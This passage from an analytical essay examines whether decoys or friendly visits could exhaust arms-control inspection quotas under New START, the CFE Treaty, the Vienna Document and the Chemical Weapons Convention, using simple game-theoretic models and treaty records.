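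A larger quota makes the violator spend more on decoys but does not deter it from using them. With six visits and no decoys, the average loss would be only 0.10. With decoys at 1 percent each, the violator stages 23, ten more than with three visits, and the loss is 0.65. The inspecting state is still better off than with three visits, but the decoys remove most of the benefit of the extra visits. If each decoy cost four times as much, the original three visits would have kept their full benefit. Better screening could raise the cost in this way.

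Nobody has published a price for a convincing decoy, so these percentages only illustrate the trade-off. A government may value a concealed weapons programme so highly that the cost of a row of empty sheds is negligible by comparison.

### What inspectors learn from a null visit

If inspections are treated as draws from a hat, a visit to a decoy rules out only that site. But inspectors who walk through a decoy might learn how to recognise others. Suppose each visit to a decoy lets them rule out one more without visiting it. With 36 sites and 18 visits, the chance of finding the one real site rises from 50 to 87 percent. With 180 sites, it rises only from 10 to about 10.5 percent, because 18 extra decoys are a small share of the total. To improve their odds much in that case, inspectors would have to learn something that exposed dozens of decoys at once, such as a missing power connection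 visible from the air.

Inspectors making 18 visits a year can check 180 fixed sites in ten years, even by plain elimination, unless the violator adds 18 new decoys every year.

### Sites that matter more than others

The sites on a real list seldom all look equally serious. Suppose 16 sites are under suspicion, and a violation would be worth 4 to the violator at any of four large sites and 1 at any of the other twelve. The inspecting state has three visits. If it picks at random from all 16, the violator uses a large site and gains 3.25 on average. If it picks only from the four large sites, each has a 75 percent chance of a visit, and the violator gains no more than 1 on average at any site.

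Four decoys that look like large sites would raise the violator's gain here from 1 to 2.5, while a hundred that look like small sites would not change it, because inspectors were never going to visit small sites. A state that ranks its suspicions can therefore ignore cheap decoys of low-ranked sites, and the violator has to imitate the top-ranked ones. The violator also has to guess the ranking, which is a good reason for the state to keep it secret.

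Violations can also differ in importance over time. Von Stengel's solution covers a violator that cheats more than once and values each success differently, such as a thief who steals nuclear material bit by bit until there is enough for a bomb. For ten events and three visits, a violator that plans two violations of equal worth causes an average loss of 0.80, compared with 0.48 for one. If the first success is worthless without the second, the loss is 0.32, and if the first two are worthless without a third, it is 0.20. The inspecting state's best odds of inspecting each event are the same in every case, so it doesn't need to know how many violations the other side plans or whether some have already happened. This holds only if the penalty is proportional to what each violation would have gained.

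### More than one suspect

The models so far have a single suspect, but an international inspectorate watches many countries with one staff and one budget. Decoys in one country can therefore draw inspectors away from a violation in another, even if the two governments don't coordinate. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort*, ask how an inspectorate should divide its effort between two countries when inspections can miss violations. If each additional inspector-day in a country adds less than the one before, the inspectorate should spread its effort over both. If each adds more, as when a small team can see almost nothing and a large one can search a whole site, it should pick one country at random and send all its inspectors there.

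Avenhaus and Kilgour also find that fixing the division of inspection effort in advance can waste a good deal of it. A treaty that gives each country its own quota fixes the division in this way, though separate quotas do stop one country's decoys from using up the visits meant for other countries.

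## Could decoys have used up New START's 18 inspections?

A fake missile base could not have used up any of New START's 18 yearly inspections, because inspectors could visit only places on an agreed list. All 18 were routine inspections, and neither country had the right to make a challenge inspection anywhere else. This ruled out the simplest way to exhaust the quota, but it also meant that inspectors could not have visited a real base built in secret.

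### What the 18 visits covered

Each side could make ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains the difference. Type One inspections took place at bases for long-range missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers. Inspectors checked the host's declared numbers, then picked one deployed missile (one in its launcher) and counted its warheads. At an air base they could pick three bombers. Type Two inspections mostly dealt with weapons out of service, at storage depots, repair shops, test ranges and the plants where the host destroyed old missiles. They also covered sites that had closed but were still listed for inspection.

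Both ceilings were annual. Neither side could make more than ten Type One inspections in a year, so unused ones lapsed, and a spare Type Two inspection could not be used as an eleventh Type One.

The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice of its team's arrival but normally named the site only after the team had landed. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and other large objects from leaving the site, and 24 hours to bring the team there.

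A host could not use up the inspection quota by obstructing visits. If transport ran late, or if the host interrupted an inspection for safety reasons, the team could cancel without the inspection counting against the quota. The same rule applied if too many weapons were away from the base. The thresholds were half of the land-based missiles, 30 percent of the submarine missiles and 70 percent of the bombers, so a host could still send 49 percent of a base's land-based missiles elsewhere and have the inspection count.

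An inspection restored to the quota was useful only if the team could return before the year ended, and each side could have only one inspection under way in the other's country at a time. In exceptional circumstances, such as after a natural disaster, a host could also temporarily exempt a facility from inspection, though the two governments agreed that this should be infrequent.

### Beyond the list

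Suppose American satellites had spotted a new row of missile-sized garages in a Siberian forest, at a location not on the treaty's list of sites. The United States could have kept photographing the garages and asked about them in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed problems with the treaty. Russia would have had to answer a request for a meeting within 15 days, but inspectors would have had no right to visit.

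A decoy in that forest would have taken up analysts' time and perhaps a diplomatic meeting, but it would not have used up any of the 18 inspections. Inspectors could not have visited a real missile base there either, so it would have needed no decoys around it.

But a hidden base needs missiles, and missiles were harder to hide. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that the United States could watch by satellite. Every missile had a unique identifier, which inspectors could check at the listed sites, and each side had to report most changes to its declared forces within five days. A violator would have had to get missiles out of the factory unseen or remove them from its declared forces later. It also could not safely hide missiles at a base it had declared closed, because Type Two inspectors might come back.

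By 2024 Russia had stopped both inspections and notifications, so that year gives some idea of what the United States could see on its own. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* reports that the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia undertook no large-scale activity above the treaty limits that year. But the department thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. American analysts thus trusted themselves to notice a large hidden force, but could not be sure how many warheads were on declared missiles, which Type One inspections had checked. They could still have missed such a force, since a well-hidden one would have left them just as confident.

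### Bait at listed sites

A host could still try to influence which listed sites the inspectors chose. Declaring false numbers would be risky, because an undeclared missile is itself a breach and the inspectors would report it. Odd but legal activity, such as night convoys at a depot that holds nothing unusual, would be safer.

The treaty limited the number of inspections at each site. At most two bases could receive a second Type One inspection in the same year, and no facility could receive more than two Type Two inspections. To attract all 18 inspections, a host would have had to stage activity at no fewer than eight bases for Type One and four facilities for Type Two.

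However, the same limits could help a violator. Once inspectors had visited two bases twice, they could not conduct another Type One inspection that year at any base they had already visited. If a host lured them into two early return visits, it would know that each other base, once inspected, was safe from Type One inspections until the next year.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) quotes a calculation by Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists. If Russia secretly put extra warheads on 10 percent of its missiles, ten random inspections would have about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one of those missiles. If decoys drew five of the inspections to bases with nothing to hide, leaving five random, the chance would fall to 41 percent. An inspecting state that chose half of its ten Type One inspections at random could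 therefore keep the chance at 41 percent or higher, however many decoys the host used. If it instead followed up every suspicion, the host could in principle divert all ten to bases with nothing to hide.

Russia could not easily have hidden the overloaded missiles among a larger number of correctly declared ones either, because every deployed missile counted toward the treaty's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

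A country could also legally draw inspections by destroying old weapons. A country scrapping solid-fuelled missiles or mobile launchers had to collect the remains twice a year and leave them available for 30 days, so that the other side could check at least half of the year's total in two visits. If it scrapped missiles at one plant and launchers at another, checking both would take four of the eight Type Two inspections. The host could time this work to draw attention away from a storage depot, but it would have to destroy real weapons, and the other side could choose not to inspect them.

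A host could also waste the inspectors' time on site. Most Type Two inspections could last no more than 24 hours, though both sides could agree to add up to eight hours. A team had at most ten people, who could work in pairs. If five pairs divided up a depot's 240 crates large enough to hold a missile stage, they would have half an hour for each crate, even if they worked all 24 hours without rest.

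### Comparing 18 visits with 28

START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010), those inspections had to cover around 70 sites in four countries, while New START's 18 covered 35 sites in Russia. The number of inspections allowed per site therefore rose from 0.40 to 0.51 a year.

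Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went further and told the Senate that there were "almost twice as many inspections per facility, per year". This is true only if each Type One inspection counts as two. That is defensible, because a Type One inspection combined a check of the declared data with a warhead count, which had required two inspections under START I. Counted this way, the ten Type One inspections and the other eight again total 28, or 0.80 per site.

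Counting an inspection twice when the team does two jobs makes sense for measuring how much the inspectors learned, but 0.51 is the better figure for judging resistance to exhaustion. The team still visits only one base, so a decoy that draws it there uses up the whole trip. By the 0.51 figure, the improvement over START I was about a quarter.

The figure of 28 also leaves out much of what START I allowed. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, a critique of the later treaty, points out that seven times a year, either side could choose bases and ask the other to display its mobile launchers and bombers there in the open. Satellites could then count the weapons without anyone using a visit. American monitors also stayed permanently at the gates of the Votkinsk missile factory, which made it harder to build up a secret stock of missiles. New START relied on the 48-hour notices and satellites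 instead, so somewhat more could go undetected.

START I also listed three "suspect sites" on each side. New START dropped this list and treated all its sites alike. Because the START I list also named specific sites, a decoy anywhere else would not have led to a suspect-site inspection.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 20 inspections each per year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and ten for the last five. Both countries had three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. After that, inspectors mainly had to check that the old sites stayed free of missiles. Ten visits to closed bases can be as useful as 20 to active ones, so the decline alone doesn't show that inspection became weaker.

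New START's quota did not change with the number of sites. If Russia had spread the same weapons over 70 sites, 18 inspections could have reached at most 26 percent of the sites in a year, down from 51 percent. Every new site would have been listed and legal. But Russia would have had to build and staff real bases, which costs far more than putting up empty sheds.

### How the two sides used their visits

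For nine years, both countries used every inspection they were allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020) counted 328 inspections by April 2020, including four that year. The other 324 are the maximum for two countries over nine years, at 18 a year each.

| Treaty year, from 5 February | By the United States | By Russia |
|---|---|---|
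| 2011–12 | 18 | 18 |
| 2012–13 | 18 | 18 |
| 2013–14 to 2019–20 | 18 each year | 18 each year |
| 2020–21 | 2 | 2 |
| 2021–22 to 2025–26 | 0 | 0 |

The State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* (2012) gives a lower figure for the second year, 14 American inspections out of 18. It counts inspections up to 18 October 2012, about three and a half months before the treaty year ended. Russia had made 12 by then. The United States had three Type Two inspections left but only one Type One. Russia could also keep count, so it knew that at most one of its bases would face a warhead check before February.

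Because both sides used their full quotas, any visit wasted on a decoy would have replaced a useful one. But neither side waited for suspicious activity before sending inspectors. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, said that when Russia declared an inspection, the United States would declare one about a day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in February 2012. Decoys might have changed where such a team went, but would not have used up the quota any faster.

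The two governments agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. Russia barred inspections of its facilities in August 2022, during talks on resuming them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. Russia turned back an American team that month. In November it called off a meeting of the consultative commission, so the United States also lost its main forum for raising such problems.

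Russia declared the treaty suspended as of 28 February 2023. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) calls this a "purported suspension" and lists Russia's failure to facilitate inspections since 2022 as a violation. In June 2023 the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas (The Washington Times, 2023). Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

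In its last six years, the treaty allowed 216 inspections, and the United States and Russia carried out four. Once Russia was willing to refuse American inspectors openly, it did not need decoys to keep them away. Decoys would be more useful to a government that wants to cheat while still appearing to comply.

None of these accounts describes an attempt to exhaust the inspection quota. The closest is Russia's 2018 complaint about submarine launchers and B-52H bombers that the United States had converted so that they would no longer count under the treaty. Russia said it "could not confirm" that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The disagreement was about how the United States had done the conversions, and nothing suggests that the United States meant to waste Russian inspections.

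A decoy campaign would probably not appear in the public record. Inspectors could not publish what they had seen without the consent of both governments, so a team that spent a day searching empty crates could not disclose it without that consent.

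## Does tying the quota to declared forces help, as in the CFE Treaty?

New START allowed 18 inspections a year however many sites a country listed. The CFE Treaty made the number a percentage of the forces each country declared, so countries with larger armies had to accept more inspections. In Dresher's model, a quota keeps its value if it grows in proportion to the list, as the CFE quota does for declared forces. Undeclared decoys don't raise the quota, so the CFE rule does nothing about them.

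The treaty counts forces in objects of verification, which are brigades, air wings, storage depots and similar units or sites that hold tanks, artillery or other equipment limited by the treaty. The *Protocol on Inspection* sets the quota as a percentage of these objects, and the percentage varies across four periods.

| Period | Declared-site quota | Share of that quota open to challenges |
|---|---|---|
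| First 120 days | 20% of objects | up to 15% |
| Next three years, per year | 10% of objects | up to 15% |
| Following 120 days | 20% of objects | up to 15% |
| Every later year | 15% of objects | up to 23% |

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains why the numbers change. In the two short periods, inspectors were checking new declarations, first of each state's starting forces and then of what remained after the required cuts. The quota was only 10 percent in the three years between because states could also watch one another destroy weapons, and those visits did not count against the quota. Under New START, a host could use up some of its rival's inspections by scrapping old missiles, but a CFE host could not do this by scrapping tanks.

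Koulik and Kokoski (1991), in *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), list the objects that each of the 22 member states declared in February 1991. Applying the percentages to five of those states, and rounding down, gives these quotas:

| State | Objects | First 120 days | Per year during the cuts | Per later year | Challenges within the later quota |
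|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 910 | 182 | 91 | 136 | 31 |
| Germany | 470 | 94 | 47 | 70 | 16 |
| France | 236 | 47 | 23 | 35 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 45 | 22 | 33 | 7 |
| Poland | 134 | 26 | 13 | 20 | 4 |

These figures cover only a state's own forces. A country that hosted foreign troops, as Germany did, had to accept more challenges because the cap on challenges depends on all the objects on its territory. Luxembourg declared two objects and Iceland none. Fifteen percent of two is less than one visit, so the protocol sets a yearly minimum of one visit to a state's objects and one challenge inspection on its territory. The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect in July 1992, so each successor state's quota depended on its own share of the forces.

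### False entries and missing ones

Suppose a state with 200 objects adds 100 false entries to its list to dilute inspections. Its quota rises from 30 visits to 45. If inspectors choose at random from the 300 entries, about 30 visits still go to real objects, so coverage of real objects stays at 15 percent. With a fixed quota of 30, only about 20 visits would go to real objects, and coverage would fall to 10 percent.

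The false entries would also be risky for the host. It would have to declare tanks at each one, and inspectors who found fewer than the declared number could ask where the rest had gone. If more than 15 percent were missing, the team could go to the place the host named. That would use up another visit, so a host could legally trigger a second inspection by sending a regiment's tanks away on exercise.

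Leaving whole units off the list, by contrast, lowers the quota, so a violator faces fewer inspections that might find them. If the same state hides 40 of its 200 objects, its quota falls from 30 visits to 24 and its challenges from six to five.

A state can also shorten its list without lying. It may treat a regiment's battalions as part of the regiment, instead of as separate objects, when they lie within 15 kilometres of one another or of their headquarters. It then faces fewer visits, although each visit covers all of the object's territory. Koulik and Kokoski cite a *Defense News* report from December 1990, a month after the treaty was signed, that NATO and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many military sites the Soviet Union had.

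### Six wasted challenges

A state with 200 objects accepts 30 visits in a normal year. Twenty-three percent of 30 is 6.9. The protocol has no rounding rule, but it obliges the state to accept "up to" 23 percent, so the limit is six challenges because a seventh would exceed that percentage.

Each challenge also uses up a declared-site visit, so six challenges wasted on decoys leave 24 visits for the declared sites, and coverage falls from 15 percent to 12. If 20 of the 200 objects hold more tanks than they should, the chance that random visits reach at least one of them falls from 97 percent to 93.

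This loss is modest because the number of challenges is capped. However many decoys a violator builds in the countryside, they can use up no more than 23 percent of the visits that would otherwise go to declared sites. The loss is also modest for the whole Warsaw Pact, the former Soviet-led alliance. Its members declared 1,507 objects, so NATO could make 301 visits in the first 120 days. By Koulik and Kokoski's formula, 301 random visits have a 95 percent chance of finding a violation if 1 percent of the objects hold excess weapons. If NATO wasted every challenge it was allowed, the remaining 256 visits would still have a 92 percent chance.

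Losing the challenges themselves is more serious. After six null visits, no state can demand to see anything that isn't on the list until the next year. Some real forces can be inspected only by challenge. Naval infantry, for example, has tanks that count toward the treaty's limits, but its units are not objects of verification. A decoy in a forest may use up the visit that would have gone to a naval infantry base.

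If challenges had a separate quota, the state in the example would have to accept 36 visits instead of 30. Deducting a declared-site visit for each challenge probably makes inspectors choosier, which helps against weak decoys. However, it also discourages them from following up a real but uncertain lead.

A challenge team has up to nine inspectors, who can split into three groups, and at most 24 hours in the area. If the area is the full 65 square kilometres, each of the three groups has almost 22 square kilometres to search. The team may also ask for a helicopter flight of up to an hour. The host's escorts can refuse entry to any building or room that people can reach only through doors no more than two metres wide. This form of managed access lets the host keep its offices and laboratories private without creating a place to hide battle tanks, which are more than three metres wide.

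### Choosing which challenges to accept

Because the host may refuse a challenge, a violator can admit inspectors to decoys, where each visit uses up quota, and turn them away from the real depot, though it must then give "all reasonable assurance" that the area holds no limited equipment. But if it accepts six inspections and refuses one, the refusal largely reveals where to look. To hide the pattern, it would have to refuse inspections at some decoys too, and those refusals would use up no quota.

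Delay may suit a violator better than refusal. Escorts can delay access to parts of a challenge area, and after four hours the team may cancel the inspection. The protocol expressly exempts an inspection from the quota if the team cancels because it was held up on the way to its first site. It contains no such exemption for a team that cancels inside the area, so a host could at least argue that the inspection counted against the quota.

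One inspecting state may use no more than half of a host's yearly quota, or 15 visits in the example. This rule covers all visits together and sets no separate limit on challenges, so one state could use all six. A government that fell for every decoy could leave its allies with no challenges for the rest of the year. A separate limit of, say, two challenges per inspecting state would prevent this.

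The negotiators considered how inspections might use up a quota. The treaty limited a challenge area to 65 square kilometres, but Koulik and Kokoski report that the limit was going to be 100 until a few days before the signing. In Germany, an area of 100 square kilometres could have included bases belonging to several countries, and inspecting them could have used up too much of Germany's quota.

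### Visits from allies

A violator might not need decoys if its allies could use up the quota. Under the CFE Treaty, each country could inspect any other member of its alliance up to five times a year, and these inspections counted against the quota. Koulik and Kokoski calculate that the six Warsaw Pact states could in principle have made 150 such inspections a year among themselves.

The smaller members' quotas would have run out before the total reached 150. Under the 1991 lists and the 15 percent rule, the six states together had to accept about 223 visits a year, and allies could have made about 110 of them. Those 110 could have included every visit to Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, and all but two of the visits to Czechoslovakia. Friendly visits could therefore have closed a small country to outsiders, but the Soviet Union, with its larger quota, would still have had to accept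 111 visits from NATO.

Koulik and Kokoski write that states may not inspect an ally merely to reduce its quota. That purpose would be hard to prove, because an inspector from a friendly country does the same things as any other. But the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and that year Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland were asking NATO to share inspection results with them.

### Where the percentages came from

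During the CFE negotiations, NATO wanted a quota based on a country's area and the amount of treaty-limited equipment there. The Warsaw Pact wanted to count military units, storage sites and training camps. Its representatives complained that NATO's formula would give the West 900 inspection days a year and the East only 400. The formula would have allowed about 800 inspections a year of Warsaw Pact facilities and 350 of NATO's, according to independent estimates. NATO officials replied that counting sites would distort the quotas, because the number of weapons per site varied greatly between states.

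The eastern method of counting prevailed, but with higher percentages than Moscow had wanted. Oleg Grinevskiy, the head of the Soviet delegation, said inspecting 7 to 8 percent of objects would be enough. To meet NATO's concerns, he then offered 15 percent for the opening checks, 10 percent during the cuts, 15 percent for the checks afterwards and 10 percent each year after that.

The number of declared units is a sensible basis for a quota of visits to those units, but a poor one for challenge inspections everywhere else. If Germany had halved its army, the number of challenges it had to accept each year would have fallen from 16 to eight, yet it would have had just as many forests and warehouses to hide tanks in. NATO's idea of including a country's area therefore had considerable merit for challenge inspections.

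In *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a study for the US Department of Energy, Houser (1990) assumed that money and politics would push both alliances towards the least intrusive inspection system possible.

American weapons scientists also tried to work out how many visits the United States should seek. *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation* (Strait and Sicherman, 2008), written before the treaty despite its catalogue date, examines the quota for the opening period. Strait and Sicherman say the number depends on how likely a government wants to be to detect a violation, how much risk of a false accusation it will accept, how much extra intrusion better verification is worth, how large a violation must be to matter militarily, and how far the government will rely on its allies' inspections. As in the test-ban talks, analysts could use statistics to set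 a quota only after somebody had made these political choices.

Strait had also examined false accusations with a colleague at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, consider an inspecting state that makes an accusation whenever its evidence passes some threshold. Let x be the chance that it accuses a state that is cheating, and y the chance that it leaves an honest state alone. The host values undetected cheating at 1 and a false accusation at 0. In between are V3, the value of complying without being accused, and V2, the value of cheating and being accused. The host does better by complying as long as

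x(1 − V2) + y × V3 > 1

Suppose V3 is 0.7 and V2 is 0.2. If x and y are both 0.7, the left side is 1.05 and the host complies. An inspecting state that accuses on thin evidence might raise x to 0.9 but lower y to 0.3. The left side is then 0.93, and the host cheats because it will probably be accused either way. If the inspecting state waits for near certainty, with x at 0.3 and y at 0.9, the left side is 0.87, and the host cheats because it will probably get away with it.

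Changing the threshold improves one of these chances at the expense of the other. Visits can improve both, because inspectors can confirm a correct suspicion and clear up a false one. Once decoys have used up the quota, the inspecting state has to judge each new satellite image without a visit, and will either miss more violations or accuse more honest states.

How much harm decoys can do also depends on how large a violation has to be to matter. According to an article that Koulik and Kokoski quote, Western experts were settling on 20 to 30 percent above the treaty's limits as the threshold for militarily significant cheating. An alliance would struggle to conceal so many tanks in a few places. Even a 10 percent excess, if concentrated at 1 percent of the objects, would put about ten times the permitted equipment at each, and Koulik and Kokoski expect that other means would surely detect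 it. An excess spread over many units is easy to find with random visits, which decoys cannot divert. The CFE quotas therefore suited their purpose fairly well, but quotas set at the same percentages would be much less effective against a violation that fits in one building.

### How the United States used its visits

NATO set up a committee to coordinate its members' inspections. For the first 120 days it allotted the United States 45 visits, according to an official American history on the Federation of American Scientists website. The committee also scheduled the teams so that inspectors from different NATO countries would not arrive at the same site at the same time or crowd into one country. Allies that are willing to share their findings can also use this kind of planning to avoid inspecting the same decoy several times.

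The Americans made 44 visits and cancelled a mission to Georgia because of civil unrest. Only one of the 44 was a challenge inspection, in Belarus, according to the history on FAS's website. The other 43 went to declared sites, so decoys elsewhere could have wasted almost none of the visits. The Americans may have made only one challenge inspection because they had few suspicions, or because they were unwilling to give up declared-site visits to pursue them.

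### The Vienna Document

A quota did run out early in the year under another European agreement, the Vienna Document. Russia suspended its part in the CFE Treaty in 2007 (van Ham, 2018, *Modernizing conventional arms control in the Euro-Atlantic region*), but other states could still inspect its army under the Vienna Document. This is a politically binding agreement among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011. It requires them to announce large military activities and lets them inspect areas where they suspect unannounced ones.

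A state has to host only three inspections a year, plus a number of evaluation visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. The inspections go to the first states to ask. The inspection limit doesn't rise with the size of a state's army, so Russia doesn't have to accept more inspections than a country with a single brigade.

Russia's 2014 inspection quota lasted less than three months. On 19 March, the day after Russia annexed Crimea, Sergei Ryzhkov, the head of its National Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, announced that a forthcoming Ukrainian inspection would be the last that year because other OSCE states had used up the quota, according to Interfax's *Defense Ministry* (2014). TASS (2014) reported that the Ukrainians had picked an area of about 13,000 square kilometres in the Belgorod and Kursk regions, along their border, to look for undeclared military activity.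 They had two days to inspect it. Russia then did not have to accept another such inspection until January 2015, and within weeks fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine.

Russia's neighbours had good reason to be alarmed, and they used the visits when they were most worried, so the quota could run out without any decoy. A quota of three is too small for a crisis that lasts longer than a few weeks, whether or not anyone is trying to exhaust it.

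Exhausting the Vienna Document's inspection quota did not end other kinds of inspection, which had separate quotas. In mid-April Anatoly Antonov, a Russian deputy defence minister, said that foreign teams had carried out eight inspections in the previous month, according to TASS's *Foreign observers carry out 8 inspections in Russia’s territory* (2014). That total combined the Vienna Document with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states could fly over one another's territory with cameras. With the Vienna Document's inspection quota exhausted, most of the eight were probably flights or evaluation visits.

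Early visits were common in other years too. On 19 February 2015 a Turkish team finished checking 16,000 square kilometres of the Rostov region, which borders eastern Ukraine. Ryzhkov said the team had found no military activity there (Equipo Nizkor, *Turkish military record no military activity in Russia's Rostov region*, 2015). If so, a visit that found nothing had used a third of the year's quota by February. Teams from Serbia and Finland were both in Russia between 16 and 20 January 2017 (Interfax, *Serbian, Finnish reps conduct inspections in Russia's Western Military District*), which left one inspection for the remaining 49 weeks.

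Neither Serbia nor Finland belonged to NATO at the time, and Serbia was on good terms with Moscow. Because the limit applies to a host's total, a friendly visit uses as much of it as a hostile one. Three friendly governments could use up a country's limit every January and shut out everyone else for the rest of the year, at little more than the cost of the air fares. Nothing in the reports suggests that Serbia's visit had this purpose, but the visit shows that the tactic would be almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary cooperation.

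The large inspection areas only partly make up for the small quota. The area Ukraine chose was 200 times the size of the largest CFE challenge area, so a host would have to place its decoys much farther from anything real. But a small team cannot search that much ground in two days. In May 2015, three Russian officers and one from Belarus inspected an area of 18,000 square kilometres in Estonia, about 40 percent of the country. They mainly inspected one infantry brigade, according to Interfax (2015). Inspectors still have to decide where to go, and a well-placed decoy inside the area could take up much of their time.

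NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, called for new negotiations on the Vienna Document in 2015. In February 2016 Antonov replied, in effect, that there was "no point" in updating it while NATO held exercises aimed at Russia and cut off military contacts. According to Interfax (2016), he added that Russia had accepted every inspection team in 2015 that it was bound to accept. The limit applies only to what a host must accept, so Russia could have admitted more teams in either year if it had wanted to reassure its neighbours.

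PIR Center (2022), a Russian research institute, later suggested that Moscow might discuss changes such as rules for inspectors' GPS equipment and the use of drones. It also suggested that Russia could be more open about its surprise readiness checks and let foreign observers fully watch its major exercises. Drones would let a team see more on each visit, and openness about exercises would resolve some false alarms before anyone used a visit to check them. But none of these changes would stop the first three applicants from taking all the visits in January. To prevent that, the OSCE states could release one visit every four months, or borrow from the CFE Treaty and limit how many inspections of a country its allies may carry out.

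## Can a vote against frivolous requests stop exhaustion?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no quota for challenge inspections, so friendly states could not use up a year's visits every January. In a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), the international lawyer Masahiko Asada notes that the treaty limits neither how many inspections a state may request nor how many it may have to receive. Instead, a council of 41 member states can vote to stop a frivolous or abusive request. This vote gives some protection against harassment but very little against decoys, because a state fooled by a good decoy has an honest reason to ask for a visit.

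### From the request to the vote

A state that wants a challenge inspection sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and 41-member Executive Council at the same time. The request must name the state to be inspected, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the observer the requesting state wants to send. It must also say which rules the other state may be breaking and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* tells states not to make unfounded requests, but it doesn't say how much evidence is enough.

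The Director-General checks that the request is complete and helps the requesting state fill in anything missing, but does not check whether the evidence is true. Preparations for the inspection then begin immediately.

The council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request. To do so, it must consider the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention and decide by a three-quarters majority of all its members. Preparations continue while the council debates, and the inspection goes ahead if the 12 hours pass without a decision.

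In the invented case at Tucker's workshop, American diplomats deliver their request at 7:45 on a Monday morning. The chairman convenes the council at one o'clock, which leaves under seven hours for briefings, debate and a vote. The opponents don't have enough votes, so the inspection proceeds. If the request had arrived in the evening, they would have had to stop it overnight.

After an inspection, the council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether the requesting state abused its right to request one. If it finds abuse, it must also examine whether that state should pay some of the cost.

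### Counting to 31

Three-quarters of 41 is 30.75, so the council needs 31 votes to block an inspection. The requesting state and the accused state may not take part in the decision, but they still count in the total if they sit on the council. If both do, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to block it.

| Parties to the dispute on the council | Members who may vote | Votes needed to stop the inspection | Members who can save it by not voting to stop it |
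|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41 | 31 | 11 |
| One | 40 | 31 | 10 |
| Both | 39 | 31 | 9 |

A member can save an inspection by voting against the block, abstaining or missing the meeting. Asada points out that even members absent for unrelated reasons in effect support the inspection.

In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden estimates how council members would have voted if the United States had requested an inspection in April 2018. Greengarden lists 12 members who would probably have supported the request, one more than the 11 needed to prevent a block. The United States is one of the 12 and could not have voted on its own request, but this doesn't hurt its case because it still leaves one fewer member who could vote for a block.

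Greengarden also recommends that several states make such a request jointly, to spread the political risk. If 11 council members did so, and all of them counted as requesting states, only 30 members could vote, too few to stop the inspection even if they all voted against it. Eleven members acting in bad faith could protect a frivolous request in the same way.

The council can reach 31 votes on routine business. In October 2023 it passed the OPCW's budget by 34 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions, according to *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024), a memo from FDD, a Washington research institute. Russia, China and Iran were among the opponents. Suppose Russia had demanded a baseless inspection of one of the 34 that month, and the other 33 had voted to stop it. They would have had two more votes than they needed, so the attempt would have failed if three of them had been absent.

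### Why a good decoy gets through

The case against relying on this vote to stop decoys has four premises:

1. The council judges a request before inspectors have seen the site.
2. It may stop the inspection only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.
3. A good decoy gives another state real evidence of a possible violation.
4. A state that reports real evidence in good faith is being neither frivolous nor abusive, and a suspected chemical weapons plant is plainly within the convention.

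If all four are true, the council has no grounds for stopping a baited request, however useless the visit turns out to be.

The first premise is true of the inspectors, but some council members have satellites and spies, and one of them might know that the suspicious building is empty. It would then have to persuade 30 other governments within 12 hours, perhaps by revealing how it knows. The host knows best what is in the building, but a host that built it as a decoy wants the inspectors to come. An innocent host facing harassment would instead send its explanations to every friendly delegation before the meeting.

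Members could get around the second premise by interpreting "frivolous" broadly, since Article IX doesn't define it. They might vote down a request because the accused state is an ally or a large trading partner. Such a vote could stop a justified request as easily as a baited one.

The third premise depends on the quality of the decoy. A requesting state with one odd photograph has a weak case, and some members might call it frivolous, but 31 would have to agree to stop it. If the host in the workshop case had staged the doctor's report, the phone call and the infrared images, the request would have contained the same words and the council would have had no more reason to stop it.

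I see no easy way to deny the fourth premise without also denying states the right to be wrong.

Baited requests could still tie up the inspectors. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, puts the number of inspectors at about 100, half as many as in the workshop case. Sending out three teams of 30 at once would leave about ten inspectors for everything else. The council is not allowed to refuse a sincere request because the inspectors are busy.

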